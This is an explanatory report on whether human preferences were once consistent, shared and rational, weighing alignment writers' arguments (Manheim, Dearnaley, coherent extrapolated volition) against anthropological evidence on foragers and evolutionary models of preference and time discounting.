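# Were human preferences once consistent, shared and rational? The claim of an ancestral equilibrium and the evidence for it

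## What the claim says and who makes it

The equilibrium claim is that human preferences were consistent, shared and rational for as long as people lived in balance with the environment that had shaped them, and that abundance and technology have since made those preferences diverge. It appears mostly in writing on ethics and on AI alignment, the field concerned with making artificial intelligence pursue what people want. Writers there use it to explain why modern people disagree so much, and sometimes to suggest where a common set of human values might still be found. The claim has no standard version. Different writers assert different parts of it, often in passing, and some parts could be true even if others are false.

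### The parts of the claim

A preference is a ranking of one option above another, which a person expresses through choices or words. A value is a lasting standard that leads to many preferences. For example, someone who values honesty will usually prefer a blunt friend to a flattering one.

A person's preferences are consistent when they fit a single ranking that does not change with irrelevant details. One test economists use is transitivity, which requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. Someone who prefers honey to meat, meat to tubers and tubers to honey fails this test, and has no best choice when all three are on offer. Another test is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option not reverse the ranking of the first two.

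*Choosing for the Right Reasons* (2023) shows how a sensible person can break that second rule. An experimenter offers a choice among gambles. Option *a* pays the chooser $10 with probability 1/2, option *b* gives a charity $6 for certain, and option *d* gives the charity $24 with probability 1/4. The chooser cares little about the charity but does not want to look selfish. Offered *a* or *b*, the chooser takes *a*, because an onlooker could attribute that to a taste for risk. Offered *a* or *d*, the chooser takes *a* again, because an onlooker could attribute that to a dislike of risk. Anyone who ranks *a* above both others should also take it when all three are offered. But then neither excuse works, since a cautious person would take *b* and a bold one *d*. If the chooser then gives to the charity, they have chosen over *a* an option they rejected when it was offered against *a* alone.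 The motive is not peculiar to modern life, since worry about looking selfish would presumably matter at least as much in a camp of thirty people who share their meat as it does in a laboratory.

A group's preferences are convergent when its members agree, or would come to agree. Preferences can be consistent without being convergent, or convergent without being consistent. Two people can each have a consistent ranking, in opposite orders, and a whole village can prefer honey to meat, meat to tubers, and tubers to honey. Convergence also doesn't guarantee peace, since two bands may both want the only spring in a dry valley.

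"Rational" has two meanings in this literature, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion. Economic rationality means choosing as if maximizing one consistent utility function, a rule that assigns every option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. The preferences can be for anything. Biological rationality means choosing in the way that maximizes reproductive success in a given environment. A person who consistently prefers collecting stamps to raising children may be economically rational but not biologically rational.

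Conversely, biological rationality can produce economic irrationality. People often ask more to part with an object than they would have paid to get it, which looks inconsistent. Friedman, in *Should Irrational Preferences Count?*, explains this endowment effect as a trait that served the reproductive interest of people who lived long ago in a very different environment, and that need not serve the person who has it now. If Friedman is right, people in equilibrium with their environment would have shown the same inconsistency.

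People also did not need to aim at reproductive success to achieve it. *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that no one before the twentieth century had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness, the measure of how well a person's genes spread, including copies in relatives. People cared about proxies such as love, friendship and family, and they still do, according to *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Although people never wanted fitness itself, it may explain why they came to want these things.

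The fourth part of the claim is environmental equilibrium, a state in which the environment changes slowly enough for inherited preferences and norms to stay fitted to it. The conditions they fit are usually called the "environment of evolutionary adaptedness". The British psychiatrist John Bowlby introduced the term in 1969 while trying to explain why infants protest so fiercely at separation, even in homes where a predator is unlikely to find them. He argued that the behaviour evolved where a lone infant was prey. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides later defined the term more strictly as a statistical composite of the past conditions that selected for a given trait, weighted by how often they occurred and how much they affected reproduction. On this definition, each trait has its own environment, which need not be one place or one period. Casual usage tends to drop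 this qualification. Alignment Forum's *Evolutionary psychology* page, for instance, gives a single date when it attributes the human brain to the "statistical regularities of reproduction 50,000 years ago".

Mismatch occurs when conditions change faster than genes can follow, so that a trait that was useful in the past does harm in the present. Sea turtle hatchlings, for example, find the water at night by crawling toward the brightest horizon, which is over the sea on an undeveloped beach but may be over a hotel on a built-up one. Their preference is still consistent, since they head for the brightest light in both cases, and still shared, since they all head for the same light, but it is no longer biologically rational. The same holds for the human taste for sugar. Mismatch alone therefore gives no reason to think that preferences became inconsistent or diverged, and an argument from mismatch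 to modern disagreement needs a further step.

The last part of the claim is that we can recover the old values and use them as a baseline, meaning a standard for judging present values. This could be false even if the rest of the claim were true. A band of foragers, people who live mainly by hunting and gathering, might have had firm and unanimous views about when to share food with strangers but left behind only hearths and stone flakes.

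### Why anyone wants a baseline

Much of the interest in a baseline comes from a practical difficulty in AI alignment. Researchers have imagined "value learning" systems, which would learn human values and then act on them. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala observes that such systems have no satisfactory definition of human values to work from, and argues that the standard concept of preference is inadequate.

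The best-known attempt at a definition is coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky extends this idea to all of humanity, arguing that an AI should act on what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster", were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together, where those extrapolated wishes agree.

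The proposal has its own terms for discussing the properties that the equilibrium claim ascribes to the past. "Muddle" is inconsistency within a person, as when Fred would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't get one. "Spread" is unpredictability in what a person would come to want. "Coherence" is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, when those wishes are free of muddle and spread and meet no strong opposition. A strong, clear preference in 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one in 60%, so coherence does not require a majority. The scheme depends on people's wishes converging enough, and Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to "fail visibly and safely" if they turned out too chaotic to extrapolate.

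Yudkowsky says of people now alive that "any given human is inconsistent under reflection", and he does not claim that people were ever free of muddle. He extrapolates forward, to what people would become. Fred, a hunter-gatherer from an invented archipelago, is his example of someone whose wishes would need a great deal of extrapolation before they could guide the design of an AI. An ancestral baseline would add a reason to expect convergence, which the 2004 proposal lacks. If everyone's values descend from one shared and consistent set, then disagreement arose later, and careful reflection might resolve it.

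### Four versions of the claim

Four texts carry the assumption, and they differ a good deal in how much of it they assert.

David Manheim's post *Values Weren't Complex, Once*, published on LessWrong in November 2018, comes nearest to stating the claim outright. It responds to a view popular on that forum. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* page, which lists the post, says that the values people want an AI to have would take a large amount of information to specify, and that no short rule generates them. The page supports this with the philosopher William Frankena's long list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, from health and knowledge to adventure and good reputation. Manheim replies that human values are complex only because people now meet their basic goals so easily. In the ancestral environment, he argues, people wanted food, victory over rivals and sex, and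 scarcity kept the list short. He concludes that as people find fewer things to need, they find more to disagree about.

So Manheim asserts simplicity and convergence but does not address consistency, which is separate from simplicity. A person who cared only about food could still have circular preferences among foods, and a person who cared about everything on Frankena's list could in principle rank it all consistently. Manheim also denies that people ever pursued reproductive success as such, repeating a common phrase in evolutionary psychology, that humans are "adaptation executioners, not fitness maximizers". Manheim argues from general considerations about drives and gives no evidence about any particular past society.

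A second version appears in a reader's comment on an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander argued that moral theories which agree about ordinary cases disagree about extreme ones. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values human achievement will both approve of a good harvest, but only the first could approve of turning the universe into nervous tissue in a state of euphoria. The reader proposed that this describes the earth only "since 1800", because wireheading (direct electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres), methadone and factory farming all depend on modern technology, so earlier people had no reason to disagree about them. On this view, the rules of a sixteenth-century Scottish barony can no longer be compared with modern ones, but they have not become false, much as Euclid's rule about parallel lines still holds on a flat plane though it fails on a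 curved surface.

This claim is about what moral systems imply in everyday cases. It is compatible with any amount of theoretical disagreement or confusion within one person's thinking. The comment's one historical example comes from China, where Jesuit missionaries and Confucian scholars supposedly agreed on what makes a man prudent. They may have agreed to some extent, but a papal ban ended the Jesuits' accommodation with Confucian ritual in the early eighteenth century, well before industry could have played a part.

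*Choice-Preference Divergence*, an unsigned and undated essay, argues from economics. It distinguishes declared preferences, which people state in words, from revealed preferences, which they show through actions that require giving something up. For example, a customer might tell a researcher that a product is worth $100, then decline to buy it for $90. Revealed preferences are the better guide to behaviour, but the essay does not equate them with human values, because people whose choices make them dangerously overweight do not want to be so. It attributes this gap to technology changing faster than genes. While technology changed slowly, genes could adapt to it, and what people chose stayed close to what helped them reproduce. Once important inventions began to arrive within decades or less, technology continued to serve revealed preferences but no longer served reproductive success.

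Here the essay makes a claim about biological rationality and equilibrium. It does not say that early people made consistent choices or that they agreed with one another, and it half concedes the opposite on agreement by saying that technology advanced human values at least for those who wielded it. It links biology to values by assuming, without argument, that reproductive fitness is "roughly analogous to human values". That assumption is hard to reconcile with the common observation that people who use contraception seldom feel they have betrayed their values.

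The most careful and most modest version comes from Roger Dearnaley, an independent alignment researcher in Cambridge, England. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, which he published on LessWrong in December 2025, offers an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition. It defines human values as the set of evolved adaptations that humans, as a social animal, have about which outcomes they prefer. The definition gives research a target, but Dearnaley admits that evolutionary psychology is far from able to list these adaptations, and that much of the field consists of plausible stories that are easier to invent than to test.

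Dearnaley says that evolved moral intuitions are not a utility function. A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, whereas these intuitions give only an approximate partial ordering, which ranks some pairs and leaves others open. They count strongly against killing everyone, against incest and in favour of fairness, but they give much less guidance on how to balance individual freedom with group cohesion. Suppose the intuitions ranked human extinction below ten other futures but did not rank those ten against each other. Then 3,628,800 strict rankings (10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1) would fit the intuitions, and an AI that followed any one of them would count as aligned by Dearnaley's definition.

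One reader objected that there is more evidence for the incoherence of human values than for almost anything else. Dearnaley answered that the definition covers only the values on which the great majority of people agree. This protects the definition but makes convergence true by stipulation, and it leaves open how much people agree on. Dearnaley adds that some of the shared values may be conditional. If people who grow up in a society under threat reliably give more weight to cohesion, then the evolved value is a rule that links upbringing to preference. Everyone could share such a rule and still disagree, in the Stone Age as much as now. Dearnaley expects a flexible species to form societies adapted to their own circumstances, so norms would vary somewhat even at equilibrium.

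Another problem with the proposal is that evolutionary psychology doesn't settle whether an AI should respect or correct an evolved taste that does serious harm in modern conditions, which is where a baseline would be most useful. Dearnaley writes that the theory is "most predictive about equilibria", and modern life is not one. For harmful tastes like these, Dearnaley uses coherent extrapolated volition, although the proposal is meant as an alternative to it. This involves asking what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and Dearnaley adds "more evolved" to the list of improvements.

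### Two different pasts

These texts disagree on when the equilibrium ended. Dearnaley places the original human environment among hunter-gatherers of the African Middle Stone Age, on the savannah and the southern coast, and regards people as progressively less well adapted to foraging elsewhere, farming and industry. Manheim's "ancestral environment" seems similar, though the post doesn't date it. The comment on Alexander's essay puts the break at about 1800. *Choice-Preference Divergence* describes a continuous change instead, which starts with the invention of language roughly 50,000 years ago, by its dating, and accelerates until genes can no longer keep up.

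That leaves two possible baselines. The first is the values of foragers in the Pleistocene, the epoch of repeated ice ages that ended about 11,700 years ago, and the second is the values of everyone who lived before industry. Farming, cities, states, writing and the world religions all arose between the end of the Pleistocene and the start of industry. A Confucian official and a Jesuit missionary belonged to literate agrarian empires, and by Dearnaley's reckoning both already lived somewhat outside the environment they were suited to.

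The choice of baseline affects what evidence could support the claim. The forager baseline rests on genetic adaptation, so the relevant evidence comes from evolutionary theory, experiments, and comparisons with living foragers, who are not Pleistocene people. The pre-industrial baseline also needs an account of norms and institutions, because genes had little time to adjust to farming. That account would have to show that the norms were stable and well fitted, which is the issue behind the economist Robin Hanson's worry about cultural drift. Written records go back only about five thousand years, so they bear directly only on the pre-industrial baseline. A medieval sermon against greed is evidence about medieval farmers and their priests, but very weak evidence about what people wanted on the African coast a hundred thousand years earlier.

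## Whether scarcity made people want the same things

Manheim argues that ancestral values were simple because scarcity kept people occupied with food, fighting and fornication. Modern people satisfy these desires easily, but on his account the drives persist even when more food or another victory makes no difference to survival or reproduction. What people pursue then depends on accident and history, so they end up wanting different things.

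One reader of Manheim's post compared this to a radio receiver that tunes itself. While reception is poor, the right direction to adjust is obvious. After the receiver locks on to the station, it keeps adjusting, but mostly in response to its own noise.

In Manheim's account, plentiful food makes people fussy about flavour. Rivalry over resources becomes a contest for status, with signals and counter-signals, as when a rich man dresses shabbily to show that he doesn't need to impress. Birth control and pornography separate sex from procreation, and sexual tastes multiply. Manheim thinks moral rules changed in the same way. Protecting relatives, babies and friends was once hard enough in itself. Now that people mostly manage it, they argue over whose welfare counts for more. A rule against hurting others, which helped to secure their cooperation, has grown into compassion for all humanity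 and for animals.

Another reader objected that differences of taste need not be moral disagreements, since two people who like different dinners can each eat what they like. Manheim doubts that anyone can cleanly separate preferences from moral values, and thinks moral values show the same pattern anyway. People who all favour saving lives still disagree about how to rank the lives of dogs, criminals and the elderly, and he regards much of that disagreement as noise.

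He adds that a small difference in moral weight can have large consequences. Suppose one person gives a farm animal no weight and another gives it a thousandth of a human's. For a herder with twenty goats, the difference amounts to a fiftieth of a person and would rarely change a decision. But people now slaughter tens of billions of farm animals a year, and across all of them the difference amounts to tens of millions of people.

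### Agreement about ordinary cases

The two people in that example might have differed all along, which is closer to Scott Alexander's argument than to Manheim's. Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) starts from the statistical fact that even when two traits are closely correlated, the person who has the most of one seldom has the most of the other. The person with the strongest arm, for example, probably doesn't have the strongest grip. Measures of happiness behave similarly. Scandinavian countries rank highest when surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotion, and African countries when they ask about meaning.

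A child learns the word "happy" from clear cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. She can't learn from those cases whether the word means satisfaction with life or cheerfulness, because the millionaire has both and the prisoner has neither. Two children may therefore learn slightly different concepts. Alexander suggests they could agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and never notice the difference, unless someone asked whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica.

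He thinks people learn morality in the same way, and compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it doesn't matter which line a passenger takes. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. A utilitarian, a religious believer and a follower of strict rules all condemn stealing from the poor, for different reasons. In everyday life they seldom face cases where their moral systems would give different answers.

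In Manheim's account of modern disagreement, abundance creates the differences in people's values, whereas in Alexander's the differences date from childhood and only unusual cases reveal them. If Alexander is right, people could have made the same judgments for thousands of years without having the same values.

Alexander also addresses consistency, and he finds the split within himself. By his own morality he should follow both the Red Line and the Green Line, and every destination beyond West Oakland seems repugnant to him. A villager might hold the same incompatible principles for a lifetime, and the villager's preferences would look consistent only because nothing had tested them.

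### Shared choices and shared values

People with different values can also make identical choices because they are poor. Here is an example invented for this report. Let x be food and y be everything else worth having, such as songs and ornaments. Ana values a combination at 0.6x + 0.4y, and Ben values it at 0.4x + 0.6y. Both need x to be at least 0.9 to survive. They can choose any point on the curve x² + y² = R², where x and y are at least 0 and R measures how rich their surroundings are.

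If survival were not an issue, Ana and Ben would each choose the point on the curve in the direction of their own weights, which is about (0.83R, 0.55R) for Ana and (0.55R, 0.83R) for Ben. At R = 1, Ana would starve with only 0.83 of food, so she has to move along the curve to x = 0.9, where y = √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44. Ben has to move further, but he stops at the same point. At R = 2, neither would starve at their preferred point, so their choices differ.

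| R | Ana chooses (x, y) | Ben chooses (x, y) | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.90, 0.44) | (0.90, 0.44) | 0 |
| 1.3 | (1.08, 0.72) | (0.90, 0.94) | 0.28 |
| 2 | (1.66, 1.11) | (1.11, 1.66) | 0.78 |
| 4 | (3.33, 2.22) | (2.22, 3.33) | 1.57 |

Their tastes never changed. An observer who saw them only at R = 1 would find perfect agreement and learn very little from it. If the two weights add up to 1, anyone who puts less than about 0.67 on food makes the same choice at R = 1, including someone who cares nothing for food beyond staying alive. Because people with different values can make identical choices under a tight constraint, even excellent evidence that people behaved alike in the past would be weak evidence for the equilibrium claim.

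Different choices don't show different values either. Ana's weights stay the same, but she takes about twice as much food as other goods at R = 1 and only one and a half times as much at R = 2. Suppose all human variety arose this way, with everyone maximizing the same stable values under different constraints. Arthur M. Diamond Jr. argues that a moral theory would then be redundant if it recommended those values and false if it recommended any others. An ancestral baseline would be redundant too, since people would still have the values it was supposed to recover.

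In this example, escaping scarcity explains why differences become visible, but not Manheim's conclusion that people find ever more to disagree about as they grow richer. Once the need for food no longer constrains either person, the distance between their choices grows only in proportion to R. Ana always takes three parts of food to two of other goods, Ben does the reverse, and Ana rates Ben's combination at 92% of the value of her own however rich they both become.

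That result requires a different set of options. Suppose Ana and Ben could trade food for other goods one for one, along the line x + y = R. At R = 1, Ana would choose (1, 0) and Ben (0.9, 0.1), which are nearly the same. At R = 10, she would choose (10, 0) and he would choose (0.9, 9.1), which she would value only 70% as much as her own choice. This is closer to Alexander's picture, in which people who care about slightly different things end up at opposite ends of the map once they can go far enough.

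### Status and other lasting wants

One reader accepted that richer people have more conflicting desires but rejected Manheim's explanation. The reader argued that people who have enough to eat mostly want status, and that this desire is as basic and universal as the desire for food. It also still serves its original purpose, because natural selection favors having more descendants than others. People can't all satisfy it, however rich they are, because one person gains status only when another loses it. On this view, modern people want the same thing and quarrel because there isn't enough of it.

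Manheim answered that tastes in food and sex don't fit this description. He also argued that, apart from wealth and political power, it is an accident which achievements bring status. Someone can put unlimited effort into becoming the best tennis player, the best player of a particular video game or the most cited researcher, and human nature doesn't determine which of these a society will admire. The reader replied that status is still one simple value, which people pursue wherever they can.

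The disagreement is partly about how finely to describe a want. "Everyone wants status" and "Ana wants to win at tennis" can both be true, so a comparison of past and present has to describe both at the same level of detail. Manheim counts "fighting" as one desire in the past but counts its modern forms separately, which exaggerates the change.

Manheim also suggested that people can escape the contest by finding niches, since being the best left-handed pitcher in the minor leagues by runs allowed is more satisfying than being 1,352,235,363rd in the world by wealth and power. The reader pointed out that many small contests with a loser for every winner still add up to zero, unless people care more about their own niche than others do. If they do, the argument is a reason to welcome divergence in what people want. When ten people all want to be chief, nine will be disappointed, but all ten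 might be content if each cared about a different prize. Scarcity may have both made people want the same things and given them more reason to fight over them.

Another reader objected that people's wants haven't changed much at all. Hunter-gatherers like happiness, meaning and validation, the reader said, as anyone can learn by talking to them, and they make plans much as other people do. The reader compared early humans to a robot that shoots at anything blue. The robot appears to have the goal of ridding the world of blue, and early humans appeared to have the goal of spreading their genes, but neither is internally guided by its apparent goal. Manheim agreed, and asked what decides people's plans once they have "already destroyed everything blue". He said the next priority is very underspecified.

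That may be true, but it is weaker than the claim in the title of his post, *Values Weren't Complex, Once*. If foragers already wanted meaning and validation, their values were never as simple as food, fighting and fornication, and poverty would at most have kept them from acting on their other desires.

### How constrained foragers were

Anthropologists have argued for decades about whether poverty made people want the same things. The American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins called hunter-gatherers "the original affluent society" at a 1966 conference and developed the idea in a 1972 chapter of that name. He argued that people can satisfy their wants by producing much or desiring little, and that foragers desire little because they have to carry whatever they own, so even a spare tool is a burden.

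Much of Sahlins's evidence concerns working time. In 1948, researchers in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, found that people in two camps spent an average of four or five hours a day getting and preparing food. The anthropologist Richard Lee studied the !Kung of the Kalahari Desert in 1964, and Sahlins calculated from Lee's figures that adults spent about 15 hours a week hunting and gathering. Millions of nutritious mongongo nuts rotted on the ground each year because nobody picked them. The Hadza of Tanzania reportedly needed less than two hours a day to find their food.

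If Sahlins was right, foragers wanted few things, as Manheim says, but scarcity was not the reason, because they had time to spare and could have gathered more food than they did. Under Manheim's theory, such people should have drifted into new and diverging pursuits, yet people in the Arnhem Land camps spent much of their free time sleeping.

David Kaplan's *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"* (2000) showed how weak some of this evidence was. One of the Arnhem Land camps was made up of nine adults the researchers had recruited at a mission station, with no children to feed. By the fifth day several of the men were so tired of wild food that they threatened to leave and buy flour and rice. Lee's original figures left out housework and toolmaking, and when he included them the total was 44.5 hours a week for men and 40.1 for women. About half of !Kung children died, and Kaplan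 quotes the demographer Nancy Howell, who spent two years with the !Kung and reported that they were very thin and complained of hunger at all times of the year.

Later studies with better data fall between the two accounts. *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society* (Bhui, Chudek and Henrich, 2019) combined 45,019 random spot checks on 863 adults in eight small-scale societies, communities with little dependence on markets or a state. Men who did no commercial work worked about 45 hours a week and women about 53, including housework and childcare. Only one of the eight groups, the Efe of central Africa, lived mainly by foraging, and it worked the second-fewest hours.

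In *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time among Agta* (2019), Dyble, Thorley and colleagues compared ten camps of the Agta, a foraging people in the Philippines. Adults had about 35% of daylight hours free, or roughly four hours a day, and less in camps that did more farming and other non-foraging work. A news release, *Farmers have less leisure time than hunter-gatherers, study suggests* (2019), reports that those who take up farming lose around ten hours of leisure a week. The Agta trade about a quarter of their wild food for rice and other goods, which makes foraging more rewarding than it would have been in prehistory, and Dyble and colleagues warn against equating leisure with affluence. Still, if farming generally reduces free time, the scarcity argument may fit pre-industrial peasants better than foragers, though farming may also have changed what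 people valued.

People can have free time even when their needs are hard to meet. When high winds destroyed most of one district's mongongo crop in 1974, the !Kung there stopped work because nothing was worth hunting or gathering. The G/wi, who also live in the Kalahari, rest from about ten until four because the midday sun could kill them. In the example's terms, both groups had free time but a low R. Foragers seem to have had plenty in some seasons and places and real scarcity in others, and Manheim's argument depends on scarcity having been the normal state.

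Even severe scarcity did not always make people choose alike. In the 1630s a French Jesuit, Paul Le Jeune, went through a famine with Montagnais hunters in eastern Canada. Whenever they caught a few beavers they held a feast for all their neighbours, and he told them it would be wiser to save some of the meat. As Sahlins tells the story, they laughed and said that they would feast again tomorrow on whatever they caught. Le Jeune and the hunters all wanted food, but they disagreed about whether to store it or share it at once. Lee observes that foragers may regard storing food as hoarding, which suggests that the disagreement was partly moral.

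Hardship could also make a person's own principles conflict, which Alexander expects only in extreme cases. Sahlins notes that many foraging peoples practised infanticide and killed old people who could no longer keep up with the camp. For most of a lifetime, a person can both care for their parents and keep the group on the move, but the two conflict once a parent can no longer walk.

Foragers with time to spare spent it in different ways. Hadza men gambled through much of the dry season, sometimes for the metal-tipped arrows they needed to hunt big game. The Murngin of eastern Arnhem Land were hardly ever idle, because they had a demanding cycle of ceremonial exchange that gave prestige to skilled craftsmen and traders. These are anecdotes, less systematic than later measurements of differences between small-scale societies, but they show people competing for status in locally peculiar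 ways without modern abundance. Sahlins suspected that colonial rule had destroyed similar ceremonies elsewhere before anyone could record them. If so, the foragers who seemed to want little may have had more elaborate wants a few generations earlier.

Kaplan's deeper objection is that Sahlins had almost no direct evidence of what foragers wanted. He inferred limited wants largely from short working hours, which is the same mistake as inferring Ana's tastes from her choice at R = 1. Foragers might work short hours because of the heat, because more work would bring in little extra food, or because they are under constant pressure to share. A !Kung hunter who has killed several large animals may stop for a while, since others would claim much of any further catch. Social pressure, like hunger, can make people behave alike without their liking it. When an elderly !Kung man asked Lee for a blanket,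 Lee told him he would only give it away. The man replied that he had been giving all his life and that, now he was old, he wanted "something for myself".

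## What evolutionary models predict about preferences

Theorists can model which preferences would have spread if the ancestral environment had been as stable as the equilibrium claim requires, and had stayed that way long enough for natural selection to run its full course. They specify how different choices affect the number of descendants, then calculate which type of chooser comes to outnumber the others. Some of these models support the idea that selection favours consistent preferences. Others predict choices that look inconsistent, and few give any reason to expect everyone to want the same things.

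### Why selection would produce preferences

An animal that inherits a fixed response to every situation doesn't need preferences. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) argues that fixed responses work badly when local conditions change too fast for selection to follow. It compares natural selection to the owner of a firm and the individual to its manager. The owner can't observe daily operations, so she rewards the manager for profit and lets him decide how to earn it. Selection has no intentions, but like the owner and manager, selection and the individual draw on different information. A forager can find out where the tubers are good this month, which no gene could record. She can't find out in one lifetime that a varied diet leads to more surviving children, but people who liked variety left more descendants, so she inherits the liking. Her utility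 function ranks the possible diets, and she works out how to get the best one.

Someone who inherited only a wish for as many children as possible would have trouble fulfilling it, because nobody has enough children to learn from experience which choices lead to more. Suppose option A leads to one child with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, while option B has the reverse odds. Someone who tries each option once and then commits to whichever did better, tossing a coin after a tie, will pick A only two times in three. Someone born with a preference for A will pick it every time, and will average 5/3 children compared with 14/9 for the person who experiments. If the two types start out equal in number, those born preferring A will outnumber the experimenters by about thirty to one after fifty generations.

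Price and Jones (2020), in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, reason similarly that fitness is determined over a longer period than a decision-maker's lifetime, so organisms need goals that give quicker feedback. The fitness-maximizers in their model treat bad outcomes as more likely than they are, which departs from the standard economic theory of choice under risk.

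Robson and Robalino's argument creates a difficulty for the equilibrium claim. If the environment never changed, selection could have fixed the best response to each situation, and their explanation for why we have preferences would no longer apply. It applies to an environment where long-run rewards are stable but local details keep changing.

It also works only as well as the brain can measure value. Robson and Robalino model an imprecise brain as one that can tell only which of several bands an outcome falls into. If there are only two bands, the best dividing line is the median outcome. Two outcomes then fall in the same band half the time, and the person has to guess, so she picks the worse one in a quarter of all choices. With ten equally likely bands, she errs in one choice out of twenty. When outcomes improve, the dividing lines have to move up too, so a person used to poor meals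 becomes good at telling bad from tolerable, while a person used to rich ones becomes good at telling good from excellent. That would account for the fussy eaters in Manheim's story of abundance, but the same mechanism would have made foragers fussier in a good season. It changes how finely people distinguish between outcomes and how pleased they are with them, but it doesn't make anyone prefer less food to more.

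### Patience

A second argument for consistency concerns how people discount the future. Economists usually assume that they do so at a steady rate, so each further year of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Robson and Robalino derive steady discounting from the arithmetic of population growth.

Take a population with three adult ages, 1, 2 and 3, and ignore sex, so that each person reproduces alone. Let *x₁*, *x₂* and *x₃* be the expected number of offspring at each age. Let *S₀* be a newborn's chance of reaching age 1, *S₁* the chance of surviving from age 1 to age 2, and *S₂* from age 2 to age 3. Let *N₁(t)* be the number of people aged 1 at time *t*, and likewise for the other ages. The people aged 1 in the next period are this period's surviving newborns:

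*N₁(t+1) = S₀[x₁N₁(t) + x₂N₂(t) + x₃N₃(t)]*

People aged 2 now are the survivors of those aged 1 a period ago, so *N₂(t) = S₁N₁(t−1)*, and for the same reason *N₃(t) = S₁S₂N₁(t−2)*. If the rates stay constant, the population settles into steady growth, in which every age group multiplies by the same factor, λ, each period. Substituting for *N₂* and *N₃* and dividing both sides by *N₁(t+1)* gives the Euler-Lotka equation:

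*1 = S₀x₁/λ + S₀S₁x₂/λ² + S₀S₁S₂x₃/λ³*

Selection favours the inherited type with the highest λ, which eventually outnumbers all the others. Suppose a woman could give up one expected child at age 1 in return for more at age 2. To keep λ the same, she would need λ/*S₁* children at the later age. If the population grows by 2% a period (λ = 1.02) and 2% of adults die (*S₁* = 0.98), she needs about 1.04. She needs more than one because she may die before age 2, and because a child born later is a smaller share of a larger population. The discount rate is therefore about equal to the growth rate plus the death rate.

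The steadiness comes from growth, which contributes the same amount in every period. The death rate can vary with age, but it depends on how old a person will be, not on how far away that age is. Someone who plans at 20 to make a sacrifice at 40 will therefore still want to make it at 40.

Foragers could hardly save or borrow, since most of their food spoiled, but Robson and Robalino argue that patience still mattered because foragers lent to their children. The Ache of Paraguay, the Hiwi and the Hadza still foraged in the twentieth century. Their young ate far more than they produced for many years, and adults produced the surplus that fed them. Foragers also owned a few lasting things, such as bows and arrows, and had to decide how much effort to put into them.

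For a number, Robson and Robalino turn to Ache birth records. They assume that a woman has a 0.15 chance each year of bearing a daughter, from age 15 to 45, and that nobody dies before 45. Then λ has to satisfy

*1 = 0.15/λ¹⁵ + 0.15/λ¹⁶ + … + 0.15/λ⁴⁵*

which gives λ = 1.057 and a growth rate, ln λ, of 5.5% a year. Such a population would double every thirteen years. Real ones did nothing of the kind, and over hundreds of thousands of years average growth must have been close to zero. With zero growth, the discount rate would equal the death rate alone, which Robson and Robalino put at about 2% for accidents and disease.

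They recover the 5.5% by assuming that most of the missing deaths came in rare catastrophes that struck everyone at once. A shared catastrophe cuts all age groups by the same proportion, so it slows population growth without changing the trade-off between early and late births. The discount rate therefore still equals the growth rate the population would have had with no deaths. For example, the assumption works with a 1% chance each year of a disaster that only 3% of people survive. This raises each person's annual risk of death by about one percentage point but lowers long-run growth by about 3.5 points, because 0.01 × ln 0.03 is about −0.035.

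A 1% annual chance means one such disaster a century on average, though Robson and Robalino suggest that events this rare could escape notice in the geological record. At 3.5% growth a year, a population would need about a hundred years to recover, so it would spend nearly its whole history recovering from the last collapse. They cite genetic evidence for only one severe crash, somewhat less than a million years ago. Steady discounting can be derived without these disasters, but the 5.5% figure depends on them.

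People who discount steadily can still do so at different rates. With zero growth and no shared disasters, people whose ancestors lost 1% of adults a year should be more patient than people whose ancestors lost 4%. In a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries, Swedes were among the most patient and Egyptians were impatient. Robson and Robalino ask whether past death rates were lower in Sweden than in Egypt, as the model predicts, but offer no data.

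### When everyone shares the same luck

Catastrophes matter so much in that calculation because they strike many people at once, and shared risk slows a population's long-run growth more than separate risk does. Suppose each person in a large population can choose between a safe option that averages 1.9 children and a gamble with even odds of 1 child or 3. If each gambler's luck is separate, about half have 1 child and half have 3, so the group doubles every generation. If a single draw decides for all of them, the whole group multiplies by 1 in a bad generation and by 3 in a good one. Over many generations, that works out to growth of about 1.73 times per generation, which is less than the safe option's 1.9.

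| Option | Long-run growth per generation | Typical descendants per founder after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble, separate luck | ln 2 = 0.69 | 1,048,576 |
| Sure 1.9 | ln 1.9 = 0.64 | about 376,000 |
| Gamble, shared luck | (ln 1 + ln 3)/2 = 0.55 | 59,049 |

Selection favours people who take the gamble when each person's luck is separate, and people who refuse it when everyone shares the same luck, even though the odds for the person choosing are the same. A hunter's luck with one antelope is mostly her own, while a drought hits every family in the valley. An economist who recorded only the odds would see the same person take the gamble in one case and refuse it in the other, and would conclude that she had contradicted herself. Her choices are consistent only if the description of each option includes what happens to other people.

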